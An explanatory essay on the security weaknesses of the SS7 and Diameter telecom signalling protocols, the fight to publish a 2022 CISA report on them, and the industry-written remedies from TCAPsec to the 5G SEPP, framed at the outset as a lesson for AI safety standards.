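# Telecom signalling flaws and what they teach about industry-written AI safety standards

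## How phone networks pass messages to one another, and who sets the rules

Signalling is the exchange of control messages that telephone networks use to set up calls, deliver texts and keep track of where each subscriber's phone is. The oldest signalling system still in wide use, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), dates from the 1970s and carries these messages within and between 2G and 3G mobile networks. It connects mobile operators all over the world, but SS7 has no built-in way for them to verify who sent a message. People with access to the system have exploited this to track phones across borders and read other people's texts.

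The phone industry has known of the problem since at least 2008 and has written several remedies, with mixed results. Its record is relevant to AI because, in both industries, the firms that must follow the rules write many of them. The companies that train the most capable AI models now draft many of the standards for testing those models and managing their risks.

### A text message to a traveller

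When a customer of a French operator lands in Brazil and switches on her phone, it connects to a Brazilian network that has no contract with her and no record of her. Using a phone on another operator's network is called roaming, and it works only if the two operators exchange signalling messages.

Her French operator keeps a central database with a record for each customer. According to ENISA's *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the record contains the customer's profile, her current location, and a secret key also stored on her SIM card. The Brazilian network requests the data it needs to check her SIM card from this database, and then the details of the services she is entitled to. It stores part of her profile in a local database, and the French database records which Brazilian network she is on.

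A friend in Lyon then sends her a text. To deliver it, the sending side has to query the French database, the only one that shows which network is serving her. The text can then travel to Brazil. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (Rupprecht, Dabrowski and colleagues, 2017) explains that when a phone is not in use, the Brazilian network has only a rough position for it, the group of radio cells it last reported from. The network broadcasts a call across that group, the phone responds, and the text arrives. The phone sends a new report whenever it moves to another group of cells, and typically about once a day even if it stays put.

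A mobile network cannot function without a fairly up-to-date record of where every phone is, and roaming cannot function unless foreign operators can query that record. The queries also need a return address, which in SS7 is a Global Title. *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines a Global Title as a mobile number that an operator uses as a network address and never assigns to a customer. The Global Titles of British operators begin with +44, as British mobile numbers do.

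### Why the home operator cannot check who is asking

When a request about the traveller reaches the French operator, it carries a sender's address, called a Global Title, that points to another operator. SS7 cannot verify that the request came from there, cannot show whether anyone altered it on the way, and does not encrypt its contents, according to *Bad Connection*, a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto (Miller and Lange, 2026).

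A 2G network makes the traveller's SIM card prove its identity by answering a cryptographic challenge, and from 3G onwards, as Rupprecht and colleagues describe, the network also has to prove its identity to the phone. SS7 has no equivalent test between operators.

Operators filter the signalling they receive, but they cannot refuse all requests from abroad, because most serve ordinary roaming (The Intercept, 2023). Ofcom points out that some harmful activities use the same types of message as legitimate services, so operators cannot block those types outright. Signalling can also be hard to secure in transit. Two operators can connect directly and secure the link between them, but many instead pay a carrier, a company that relays signalling among operators and other carriers. Each carrier can protect traffic only up to its own boundary, and ENISA concluded that no one can guarantee end-to-end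 security under this arrangement.

Newer phones are also exposed. Ofcom explains that where older networks still provide fallback coverage, phones register on 2G or 3G as well as on 4G and 5G, so an SS7 query can locate someone who is not using a 2G or 3G service. British operators have promised to end 2G and 3G service by 2033 at the latest, but they will still have to keep their SS7 connections for customers who roam in countries that still have the older networks. Diameter, the protocol that does the same work between 4G networks, offers stronger protections, but operators have largely not used them.

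### A design from the age of telephone monopolies

SS7 was written by the CCITT, a committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In the mid-1960s the committee had designed a predecessor, No. 6, which moved control messages from the voice circuit to a separate channel. The National Communications System's *Signalling System No. 7 Standardization* (1998), a US government bulletin, gives the reasons: faster call set-up, better use of voice circuits, support for services that depend on databases, and tighter control of fraud. In the older method, control tones travelled over the same circuit as the conversation, where a dishonest caller could reach them. The designers were therefore guarding against customers, and the bulletin does not describe other telephone companies as a threat.

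No. 6 proved slow and inflexible, and the committee began work on a replacement almost at once. It published the first CCITT *Specifications of Signalling System No. 7* in 1980, and carriers began installing the system in the mid-1980s. There were few carriers then, and most were state-owned. FTZ's *1 TR 7; Teil 2* (1987), a guideline for the West German post office's national network, takes its text directly from the CCITT volume. The United States was the large exception to state ownership, but control there was also central. The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information (1992) recalled that AT&T alone was responsible for the long-distance network until the break-up of the Bell system. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes in *SS7* a time when access was tightly controlled and operators assumed one another's good faith.

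SS7 was first used to set up and end landline calls. Engineers then added a general way to query databases, at first so that exchanges could look up where to route freephone numbers, and mobile networks later used it for their own records. Landlines have fixed addresses, so their records held little that would help anyone track a person, but once the records described phones that move, the same kind of query could reveal where someone was.

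This is why specialists do not call the weakness a bug. Miller and Lange attribute it to the design of the global system and the way operators do business, not to software faults or misconfiguration. Lazanski (2016), in *Interconnect Security*, a presentation given for the GSMA at an ITU workshop, said that "SS7 is not broken and it never has been secure". The same slides list misconfiguration and poorly secured equipment among the things that had raised the risk, so an operator's own practices clearly affect how exposed its customers are. But the equipment does what the specification requires, so a manufacturer cannot patch the weakness as it could a bug. A cure would mean changing the specification, and the equipment, in every network that connects to the others. By Lazanski's account, the GSMA put its effort into workarounds.

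### How the circle grew

The assumption of good faith suited a small group of operators. Deregulation then opened national markets to new companies, and each new operator needed a connection to all the others. Miller and Lange put the current number of operators at over a thousand. ENISA counted more than 2,000 in 2018, but that total included 992 virtual operators, which sell mobile service over another company's radio network, and 260 sub-brands. The agency called the new environment a "Wild West" and thought the old one had been safe because it had so few providers.

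Operators now share the signalling network with other businesses, including companies that send appointment reminders and login codes by text, connect vehicles and meters, look up which network a number belongs to, or test operators' defences. Some of them have rented Global Titles from operators, a practice that has been abused before. Others run platforms that send queries for paying customers, and Miller and Lange warn that a customer could misuse such a platform to gain indirect access to a network that is supposed to be private. ENISA doubted that operators would ever end this access, because it earns them money. Lazanski had already told the ITU workshop that keeping intruders off the network was impossible and that the industry should concentrate on detecting them.

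### What a false message can do

An intruder can find out roughly where a phone is, and follow its owner by repeating the query. They may also be able to divert calls and texts, including the one-time codes that banks send to confirm a payment. They can commit fraud by dodging charges, stealing prepaid credit or impersonating a customer. False messages can cut off a single subscriber or disrupt service across part of a network. Ofcom adds that, in extreme cases, people may face physical harm or intimidation. Customers can do little beyond encrypting their communications, because the messages pass between operators and don't involve the phone's settings.

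How often each of these happens is much less certain. When ENISA surveyed 39 European operators in 2017, 33 reported text-message spam sent through signalling, 19 reported location tracking and 16 reported subscriber fraud. Five had seen texts intercepted, and one had seen calls intercepted. ENISA thinks the tracking figure is probably too high, since a badly configured foreign network can look like an attacker. Other figures may be too low, because an operator that does not monitor its signalling has nothing to report. ITU's *SS7 vulnerabilities and mitigation measures for digital financial services transactions* (2019) describes a separate survey in the developing world, in which more than 70% of the regulators and operators who replied did not know whether their networks were under attack. ENISA's counts are best taken as a sign of which abuses operators notice.

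### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

Four kinds of body write rules for signalling. One is ITU-T, the ITU's standardisation arm and the successor to the CCITT, which has both governments and companies as members. Its standards are called Recommendations, and ITU describes them as non-mandatory until a country adopts them in its law. ITU says operators mostly comply anyway, because the Recommendations allow networks to interconnect worldwide. Under the treaty text that ITU member states negotiated in 2012, operators "should comply" with the Recommendations as far as practicable, but mentioning them in the treaty does not give them the treaty's legal status. ITU-T still maintains SS7. Its *Introduction to CCITT Signalling System No. 7* (1993) remains in force, and in 2026 ITU-T issued a new Recommendation on detecting and countering signalling attacks.

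3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards bodies in Asia, Europe and North America, writes the specifications for newer networks. It has specified every mobile generation since 3G, according to *3GPP*, a page by ATIS, its North American partner. The regional bodies then turn these specifications into standards. Companies do most of the drafting. 3GPP counts 856 member companies and organisations, which join through one of the regional bodies, and it held 176 meetings in 2025. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that six companies, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE, made 54% of the written contributions to the 5G specifications between 2016 and October 2023.

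Neither ITU-T nor 3GPP can fine an operator. Operators follow their standards because equipment that departs from them may fail to connect, and an operator that cannot connect loses calls and customers. This puts strong pressure on operators to implement the parts of a standard that calls and texts depend on, but hardly any to implement parts, such as security features, that a network can leave out while everything still appears to work. As early as 1998, the National Communications System warned that carriers had put into service only a portion of what the SS7 standards described.

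The GSMA is a trade association, not a standards body in the ITU's sense. It writes security guidelines and codes of conduct for its members, connecting the specifications to daily practice. In 2016 its Fraud and Security Group included 279 operators and 104 associate companies. Operators respect the guidelines, but ENISA found that they generally used them as a template rather than a checklist. The GSMA also invites companies to declare that they follow its code on renting out Global Titles.

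Only national regulators and legislatures can make rules compulsory. Ofcom allocates British mobile numbers, so it can attach conditions to the Global Titles that operators make from them, and a 2021 law separately requires operators to secure their networks. Such powers vary between countries and can miss the problem. ENISA noted that in 2018 the EU's framework directive for telecoms covered only the availability of service, which secretly tracking a phone does not interrupt. Signalling also crosses national borders, beyond which a regulator has no authority. ITU's *Digital financial services security recommendations* (2026) urge regulators everywhere to set minimum security duties and to make operators report signalling incidents, but like most ITU publications they are not binding.

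## How the flaw became known, and what was kept from the public

Academic warnings about SS7 go back at least to 2001, when Lorenz, Moore and colleagues at the University of Tulsa published *Securing SS7 Telecommunications Networks*. The paper catalogued ways of attacking the system and proposed defences. Few outsiders could test such claims, because testing them required a connection to the signalling network.

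### Public demonstrations and the first known thefts

Tobias Engel, a German security researcher, brought the problem to a wider audience in December 2008. At the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference, he showed that a person with access to SS7 could find out roughly where a phone was from its number alone. In December 2014 he returned to demonstrate more precise tracking, and Karsten Nohl, a cryptographer from Berlin, showed at the same conference that an intruder could also listen to calls and read texts. Nohl repeated the demonstration in 2016 for the American television programme *60 Minutes*, targeting Ted Lieu, a member of Congress who had agreed to take part.

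In May 2017 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that thieves had used SS7 to empty bank accounts in Germany. They had stolen customers' online banking details, then diverted the texts containing the banks' one-time codes. The operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that the attacks had taken place in January, through a foreign operator's network. The thieves used a technique that researchers had shown on stage two years earlier.

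By then the US government had also documented the risk, in a study of mobile device security that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in April 2017. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025), a court filing by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington, cites that study for its list of possible abuses, from tracking phones to overhearing calls.

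By mid-2017, anyone who looked could learn what an intruder might do with SS7, but it was much harder to learn how often intrusions happened, on which networks, and which operators had put up defences.

### What stayed inside the industry

3GPP and ITU-T publish their specifications for anyone to download, but the GSMA restricts its detailed signalling guidelines to members. The GSMA's public report *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape* (2023) describes some of the previous year's main threats, drawing partly on reports from the association's security community, and encourages members to apply its guidelines. Customers, journalists and legislators can therefore learn that the guidance exists, but because they cannot read it, they cannot check whether a particular operator follows it.

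Private companies also hold most of the attack data. A signalling firewall can record suspicious messages, but the operator or the firewall's supplier decides what to release. Security companies publish some findings, usually pooled and without operators' names, and these can quickly go out of date. In 2025, EPIC cited reports from 2017 and 2018 by Positive Technologies, a company that tests operators' networks, as evidence that phones often drop back to older protocols for calls and texts.

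American operators did not have to tell the government how well their defences worked. The Record's *FCC to probe ‘grave’ weaknesses in phone network infrastructure* reports that in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked carriers for specific examples of breaches. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the three largest carriers and their trade association, CTIA, replied that their firewalls were working and that the FCC needed neither audits nor compulsory reporting of success rates.

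CTIA added that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had detected no such incidents since 2018. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, this claim referred to tracking the location of people inside the United States. But Kevin Briggs, a telecoms security specialist at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects critical infrastructure, told the FCC of numerous successful attempts to locate users of American networks. He was writing in a personal capacity and citing reports the public could not see. IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024) reports that he also thought the abuse might extend to monitoring calls and texts, delivering spyware, and influencing American voters by text message from abroad.

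These two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because CTIA spoke only about what four carriers had detected, while Briggs described providers across the country. But nobody outside the carriers and the government could tell how much of the difference came from smaller carriers, older incidents or attacks that the big four had missed, so outsiders who wanted the FCC to act had to choose which account to believe.

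### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this material private. A filtering guideline lists which messages operators should block and which they should check, so an attacker who reads it can look for what gets through. In ordinary software, a researcher commonly reports a flaw to the manufacturer, allows some weeks for a repair, and then publishes. No manufacturer can repair SS7 that way, so each operator has to add its own defences, and some do so years after others. Early publication could give attackers a long time to exploit the slowest operators, and naming a badly defended operator could also help attackers. Operators may also share incident reports with one another more freely if they expect the reports to stay private.

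This argument is much stronger for technical detail than for general results. Surveillance companies already knew how to exploit SS7, and anyone else could have learned the outline from the talks of 2008 and 2014. Attackers would gain little from a yearly count of blocked messages or the share of operators that had installed a firewall, but legislators would need those figures to decide whether voluntary guidance was enough. Withholding the results mainly protected operators from awkward questions, although withholding the guidelines might have protected customers.

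### The report CISA commissioned in 2022

The longest fight over public access was about a US government report. In June 2022, independent experts completed a 111-page study of the country's phone networks for CISA, under a contract with the DHS Science and Technology Directorate. CISA did not classify the study, but marked it "For Official Use Only" and did not publish it until a lawsuit led to the release of a redacted version in November 2026.

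The experts described the situation as "perilous". Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg News article based on the released copy and on interviews, reports that they found "major structural vulnerabilities" that put national security at risk and left the country open to foreign spies. They thought an attacker anywhere in the world could easily compromise American networks, and that few people yet understood this. Much of the study deals with SS7, but EPIC notes that it also covers Diameter and recommends security improvements. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon whose staff had read it, said it also discusses matters senators had raised with the FCC in 2021, when they worried that foreign companies were running rural American networks remotely and that some of these companies might be working with surveillance firms.

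The document's title is probably *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*. Wyden had always called it that, and the same wording appears in the U.S. Senate's *Telecom Cybersecurity Transparency Act* (2025), a bill he wrote to force the document's publication. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, also uses "insecurity". EPIC called it *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022* on the day of release, probably by mistake.

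CTIA responded that the study contained nothing new about the security of American networks. It said that the 4G and 5G networks Americans rely on every day do not use SS7, and that the industry had already dealt with the problem through best practice and investment. The response did not address Diameter, which the experts also examined, or Americans who travel to countries where operators still run 2G and 3G. If the study really contained nothing new, publishing it in 2022 would have given attackers very little help.

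CISA's more substantial criticism was that the experts made technical claims without giving the information needed to check them. The agency said this in court to explain why it had not adopted the recommendations. The criticism is a reason for caution about the more alarming findings, particularly since the public has only a redacted copy. But it is an odd reason to withhold the study, because other specialists could have tested the claims if they had been able to read them.

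### Why the agency held it back

Officials gave different reasons for secrecy at different times. In its letter refusing EPIC's request, DHS (2024) said it was withholding all 111 pages because release would "discourage the expression of candid opinions" among its staff. It did not argue that the contents would help attackers, the usual defence of secrecy in this field.

Briggs, who was involved in commissioning the study, gave Bloomberg another explanation. He said he had repeatedly urged his superiors to publish it and circulate it among lawmakers, but they refused, telling him that its criticism of the industry's security and its call for more regulation would damage CISA's relationship with telecoms companies. CISA, which laid him off in 2025 during the federal job cuts, declined to comment to Bloomberg. This is one former employee's account, and he wanted the study published, but it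 is plausible because CISA had little power to compel phone companies and depended heavily on their cooperation. That gave the agency a motive to avoid embarrassing the companies, even when its own experts thought they needed stricter rules.

### Wyden's campaign

In July 2022, a month after the experts finished the study, Wyden began asking CISA to publish it. In the autumn of 2023 the agency let his staff read it at its offices but would not give them a copy. EPIC has since said that CISA shared the study with federal agencies and members of Congress and their staff, though this may mean only that CISA let them read it. As far as Wyden knew in July 2025, his was the only Senate office that had read it.

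Senator Ron Wyden wrote to President Biden in February 2024, accusing CISA of "actively hiding information" from Americans, but no action followed. Later that year the FBI and CISA confirmed that Chinese government hackers had broken into several American phone companies in an operation known as Salt Typhoon. In December 2024 news reports, including Firstpost's *Israel, China, Russia and Iran spying on US citizens using SS7* (2024), said DHS had identified those four countries as the main ones exploiting SS7 against people in the United States. DHS had thus told Congress or the press which governments were responsible while still refusing to release any page of the experts' findings.

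In April 2025 Wyden placed a hold on Sean Plankey, President Trump's nominee to lead CISA, until the agency released the study (Wyden 2025, *Nomination of Sean Plankey*). A hold does not defeat a nominee, but it prevents the Senate from speeding the matter through by unanimous consent and makes it spend time on debate and a vote. *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee*, from the senator's office, cites a 2018 precedent in which a hold on another DHS nominee led the department to release details of phone-surveillance devices detected around Washington.

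The tactic worked only in part. In July 2025 the Senate passed Wyden's bill, which would have given DHS 30 days from enactment to release the study in full. Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025) quoted a CISA spokesperson saying the agency intended to publish "with proper clearance". In November the study was still secret and the bill was awaiting a House vote, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. That month Wyden and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to the heads of DHS and national intelligence to ask again for the study's release. They also wanted the FCC to keep mandatory minimum security standards for the sector.

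### EPIC's lawsuit and the release

EPIC instead requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act on 12 March 2024. The act entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. EPIC asked for fast handling and wrote to DHS five more times before the department refused on 19 November.

The refusal relied on the "deliberative process" privilege, which protects advice and opinions that officials exchange before making a decision. In its appeal, EPIC (2024) argued that outside experts had written the study, so releasing it would not reveal what agency staff thought. This point was not decisive, because American courts have sometimes allowed agencies to claim the privilege for advice from consultants. EPIC had a stronger argument for releasing the study's factual material, because the privilege does not cover facts that reveal nothing about the deliberations, and an agency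 must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the rest. DHS had not explained why every sentence of the 111-page study was exempt, or which decision the study had been meant to inform.

Wyden made the same argument in the Senate but went further, calling the study a technical document that did not recommend or discuss specific policy options for CISA. This is hard to reconcile with EPIC's description of the released copy, Briggs's recollection that the study recommended more regulation, and CISA's own statement that it had decided against adopting the recommendations. The study evidently does contain advice, which would have justified removing some passages, but CISA could still have released the technical findings.

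DHS had 20 working days to decide the appeal. In May 2025, almost five months after receiving the appeal, the department told EPIC that it had not yet assigned the case to a judge, and on 4 June EPIC sued. CISA argued in court that the document was privileged, but eventually handed over a redacted version. EPIC published that version on 19 November 2026, exactly two years after DHS had refused to release any of the document.

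Wyden maintains that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and so prevent Salt Typhoon. Wyden (2025), in *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*, also blames that breach on companies that failed to install security updates and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Those failures are separate from the design of SS7. A former official told Bloomberg that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but got into the networks by other means, so better SS7 defences alone would probably not have stopped them. Wyden's argument depends on Congress passing broader rules quickly, which it had not done after the demonstrations of 2014 or the thefts of 2017.

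Still, a demonstration by a hacker is easier to dismiss than a warning from experts the government had hired. Carriers could tell the FCC in 2024 that audits were unnecessary while CISA had not published a study calling for more regulation. Briggs alluded to non-public reports in his reply, but EPIC and other industry critics could not quote them. In its comments to the FCC that year, EPIC could only point out that the study existed and that CISA had still not released it.

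## The fixes the industry wrote

3GPP published a cryptographic remedy for SS7 in 2001, seven years before Engel first showed the public how to track a phone. The industry has since added guidelines for filtering signalling, a 4G protocol that supports encryption, and a security gateway for 5G. An operator can install a filter on its own, but the cryptographic remedies work only between operators that have both adopted them, which has been their main difficulty.

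### Encryption for SS7

The first remedy, MAPsec, protected messages in the Mobile Application Part (MAP), the part of SS7 that mobile networks use to ask one another about subscribers. Two operators would agree on secret keys, and the sender would use them to add a check value to each message. The receiver could then verify that the message came from its partner and that nobody had altered or replayed it. The operators could also encrypt the contents. According to 3GPP's record of the specification, *Mobile Application Part (MAP) application layer security*, the first approved version dates from mid-2001. In June 2007, 3GPP replaced MAPsec with TCAPsec in its newest set of specifications.

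TCAPsec covered more kinds of message, and it did the cryptography in gateways at the edge of the network rather than in individual pieces of equipment. ETSI's *Transaction Capabilities Application Part (TCAP) user security* (2007), the European edition of the specification, describes SS7's lack of security as a known weakness that was no longer offset by the small number of operators on the network. ETSI published it eighteen months before Engel's first talk.

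An operator reading the specification would have found reasons to wait. ETSI expected the benefit to grow gradually as more of an operator's partners joined. Stopping every forged or altered message would require all interconnected operators to send all their SS7 traffic through the new gateways. The first operators to invest would therefore have paid the full cost while still accepting unprotected messages from everyone else, because refusing them would have cut off their customers abroad.

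Each pair of operators also had to agree on keys. The 800 full GSMA members that ENISA counted in 2018 could have formed 319,600 pairs. The real number would have been smaller, because no operator roams with every other one and carriers could have taken on some of the work. But a large operator might still have had to negotiate keys with hundreds of others and replace those keys from time to time.

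The engineers had meant to automate this. In a 2001 working paper, 3GPP's security group postponed automated key exchange to the second version of MAPsec. That November, Hutchison 3G UK's *Update on changes to MAPsec Release 5* (2001) reported that the scope of the draft second version now included automatic key management. Yet the contents list for the last version on the retailer standards.ie has only one entry on the subject, guidelines for manual key management. The TCAPsec specification has a similar annex, and its contents list has no section on automation either.

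TCAPsec let two operators protect their messages from end to end, so they did not have to trust the networks between them. But some carriers have to change messages to do their job, for example when they steer travellers towards a preferred network or relay texts between operators that use different systems. For those services, ETSI specified an arrangement in which each leg was protected separately and the operators trusted the carrier in the middle.

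Even if every operator had adopted TCAPsec, it would have verified only who sent a message, not why. ETSI noted that the gateways did not check the contents of messages, and that operators might still need to screen particular types. A query from a genuine operator would have passed even if the operator had sent it on behalf of a surveillance company.

*Computational Security Analysis of the UMTS and LTE Authentication and Key Agreement* (2012) found that the specification mandated TCAPsec for SS7 traffic between operators and made it optional only inside a single operator's network. There is no public sign that operators used it on any scale. When ENISA asked European operators in 2017 which defences they had, none of the measures it named in the results was cryptographic protection of SS7, though ten of the 39 operators ticked "other", which could include it. A few had set up secure direct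 links with a small number of partners, but ENISA thought that could never work for all their partners. In *Interconnect Signalling Security* (2019), Maxwell, a GSMA director, listed monitoring, testing, filtering, firewalls and data analysis as the approaches open to operators, and did not mention encryption.

### Filters at the edge of the network

The GSMA instead offered workarounds for a system that had never been secure, as Lazanski acknowledged in 2016. It advised operators to monitor and filter the messages they received and to adopt a technique called home routing. Lazanski's slides also listed two projects as under way, one to assess whether the standards needed amending and one to consider a programme to check that companies complied.

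With home routing, the French operator accepts a text for the French traveller and delivers it without revealing which Brazilian network is serving her or the permanent identifier on her SIM card. Ordinarily the sending side learns both. Home routing makes tracking harder, and the operator can adopt it without its partners changing anything. It was also the most common defence in ENISA's survey.

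Filtering takes more judgement, and the GSMA's main guide to it is a document called FS.11. The guide is open only to members and, as ENISA reported in 2018, to EU regulators that ask for it. Its classification of messages is public, because speakers have explained it at open events. *Vulnerabilities, Potential Risks and Recommendations* (2018), a set of slides from an ITU workshop, sorts incoming messages into three categories:

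- **Category 1** consists of messages that an operator should normally receive only from inside its own network, or from a partner with which it has a special agreement. If one arrives from anywhere else, the operator can block it because of its type alone.
- **Category 2** consists of messages about a visitor that only the visitor's home operator should send. The Brazilian network has good reason to accept instructions about the French traveller from her French operator, but not from a company in a third country.
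- **Category 3** consists of messages about a customer abroad that only the network she is visiting should send. The French operator needs these, since one of them tells it that she has arrived in Brazil.

The third category is the difficult one. When a Brazilian network reports that the traveller has just switched on her phone there, the French operator cannot block the message without leaving her with no service. It has to decide whether the report is plausible, for example by comparing it with her last known position. If she was on a network in France a minute ago, she cannot be in Brazil now, but if that was yesterday she may well be. A false report can have the same content and format as a genuine one, so a filter that checked only the type of message would admit both or reject both.

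Enea's *Navigating the future* compares the first two categories to a checklist that changes little once an operator has worked through it, and says the third needs continuous review. Enea sells signalling firewalls, so it gains if operators believe their defences need constant upkeep. The categories still support its point, because an operator can list in advance the messages that should never come from abroad, but it has to keep learning how travellers and the networks they visit behave.

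Filtering can do harm by blocking legitimate traffic or by letting attacks through. ENISA warned that an operator may be liable for the consequences if it mistakes a badly configured foreign network for an attacker and blocks it. To catch every attack, the operator has to inspect all the traffic on all its links to other networks, because traffic is normally spread across those links. Lazanski added that some equipment could not filter at all, and that filtering used processing power.

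A firewall in France protects the French operator's systems. Even if it is carefully maintained, it cannot protect the records that the Brazilian network holds about the traveller while she is there, since messages about her can go directly to Brazil. Lazanski told operators that securing their own network was "not enough" for this reason, and ENISA likewise found that a filter could protect customers at home well but could not easily protect those who were roaming or visiting. An operator can install a filter on its own, but its customers abroad depend on the filters of whichever network they have joined.

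The guidelines also differ in what they cover. ITU's *Technical report on SS7 vulnerabilities and mitigation measures for digital financial services* checked four of them against eight common kinds of abuse. FS.11 covered location tracking and false sender addresses but not the interception of calls and texts, for which operators needed another GSMA document, FS.07. ITU called a third document a toolbox because not every measure in it would work in every network.

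The GSMA describes enforcement of FS.11 as "Voluntary" and certification as "Self-assessment", and it uses the same labels in *FS.07 SS7 and SIGTRAN Network Security* (2017). An operator therefore decides both whether to follow the guidance and whether it has succeeded. The GSMA has done more to help operators learn from one another, through a platform where they share the addresses and patterns behind suspicious traffic. It says that commercial suppliers had added data feeds by 2024. Sharing is most useful for the third category, where a message that looks harmless to one operator may be part of a pattern that another has already recognised.

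### Security that Diameter already had

Diameter gave the industry a second chance to authenticate senders. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, designed the basic protocol to check users' identities and track their usage, and 3GPP adapted it for mobile networks. Diameter can run over TLS, which also secures web pages, or IPsec, which secures traffic between computers at a lower level. Either would let two neighbouring machines verify each other and encrypt their traffic.

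The standard requires every implementation to support TLS or IPsec, according to CSRIC's *Recommendations to Mitigate Security Risks for Diameter Networks* (2018). CSRIC, the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council, advises the FCC and draws most of its members from industry. The group that wrote the document included people from AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, and a CTIA executive edited it. But manufacturers can meet the requirement without any operator turning encryption on, and Miller and Lange found that operators largely left it off. They kept trusting their partners, as they had with SS7.

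A Diameter message between two operators may pass through several carriers, and each machine on the way deals only with its immediate neighbours. Encrypting each link therefore proves only who the last carrier was, not who wrote the message. CSRIC reported that nothing verified the original sender of a message relayed this way or protected the sender's address from alteration. Equipment makers and operators regarded a false network identity as the greatest threat to Diameter.

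CSRIC nevertheless advised against IPsec between operators, expecting "very limited benefits" for the cost and complexity. It argued that abuse came from a rogue system that the target network had accepted as a partner, not from people tampering with messages in transit. Protecting the whole route would require every company along it to cooperate, and American rules don't cover most of them. It might also interfere with lawful wiretapping.

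The argument about rogue partners is sound for encryption, because encrypting a connection doesn't protect against a dishonest partner at the other end. It is weaker against authenticating the original sender. Authentication would make it much harder to pose as another operator, the threat that most worried CSRIC's own experts, though it would not stop someone with a genuine operator's credentials. Coordinating so many companies was difficult, but by CSRIC's account few carriers had 4G roaming agreements at the time, so there were fewer partners to coordinate than there would be later.

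Instead of encryption, CSRIC recommended blocking certain messages, monitoring the rest and installing firewalls, which it called the successful "playbook" from SS7. It thought that filtering according to the GSMA's guidelines would reduce the risk most. The main guideline for Diameter, FS.19, sorts messages into the same three categories as FS.11 and adds checks on the lower layers of the connection. It therefore has the same weakness, since filtering the third category still depends on judging whether a message is plausible. However, Miller and Lange cite an annex to FS.19 in which the GSMA sets out a stronger remedy, a way of securing Diameter from end to end.

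CSRIC also suggested that North American operators form a "circle of trust" and revise their contracts to stop partners from misusing connections. It proposed reconsidering end-to-end authentication for 5G, where engineers could build it in from the start.

ENISA's survey gave some reason to doubt that the old approach would be enough. In the same month as CSRIC's report, the agency wrote that Diameter had inherited many of SS7's weaknesses and might in theory be easier to exploit because it ran on internet technology. None of the 39 operators reported a real attack on Diameter, but many were not monitoring it. Asked about 5G, 28 feared that the same vulnerabilities would remain. Eleven worried that securing Diameter from end to end would make it incompatible with existing connections.

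### A gateway for 5G

5G networks replaced Diameter with a protocol based on web technology for most signalling between operators, and 3GPP added a gateway to protect it, the Security Edge Protection Proxy (SEPP). Each operator places a SEPP at its border, so signalling to a foreign network passes through the operator's own gateway and then the partner's.

According to *Towards 5G Zero Trusted Air Interface Architecture* (2022), the gateways authenticate each other, encrypt the messages between them, and detect any alteration. The SEPP also hides the layout of the network behind it and can filter messages and limit traffic, according to *5G Network Security Practices* (2024). It thus combines two earlier approaches, the cryptography of TCAPsec and the filtering of FS.11.

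3GPP also had to accommodate carriers, as it had with TCAPsec. When two gateways connect directly, TLS can protect the whole message. When a carrier in the middle needs to read or adjust part of it, the operators can use an option called PRINS, which protects selected parts and leaves open those the carrier needs to route the message. The carrier has to sign any changes it makes, so the receiving operator can see who changed what. This improves on SS7 and Diameter, in which a carrier could alter a message without leaving any trace the receiver could check. PRINS still leaves some information visible to intermediaries, and operators have to settle which changes they will accept.

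The SEPP verifies which network a message comes from, but not whether that network has a good reason to send it. If an operator sells access to a surveillance company, or an intruder takes over its systems, the messages will arrive with valid credentials. Operators therefore still need plausibility checks, and the GSMA has written a separate guide, FS.36, to the threats and countermeasures between 5G networks. The GSMA's *Interworking Security* page lists FS.36 as available only to members, while a guide to exchanging the certificates and keys that the new gateways depend on is public.

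Some operators will not run their own gateway. The GSMA has approved "hosted" and "outsourced" arrangements, in which another company supplies or operates the SEPP. This may be the only option a small operator can afford, but the company running the gateway may be able to read the traffic it decrypts, and may hold the credentials that prove the operator's identity. A provider that served many operators would also be an attractive target for attackers.

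5G also left some security optional. *5G System Security Analysis* (2021) lists TLS between the main functions of a 5G core network as the operator's choice. This finding concerns connections inside a network, not the link between two SEPPs. An operator can therefore protect its border well but have little protection inside its network.

The greater limitation in 2026 is that few operators use the gateway for roaming. The SEPP is part of "standalone" 5G, in which the whole network is new. Most operators began with the cheaper "non-standalone" 5G, which connects 5G antennas to an existing 4G core and so still uses Diameter. *The number of 5G SA launches reached record levels in 2025*, by the research firm Analysys Mason, counted 384 commercial non-standalone networks and 85 standalone ones up to January 2026. Calvert (2026), the GSMA's head of networks, wrote in *5G Standalone* that about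 a quarter of operator groups had deployed standalone 5G at scale.

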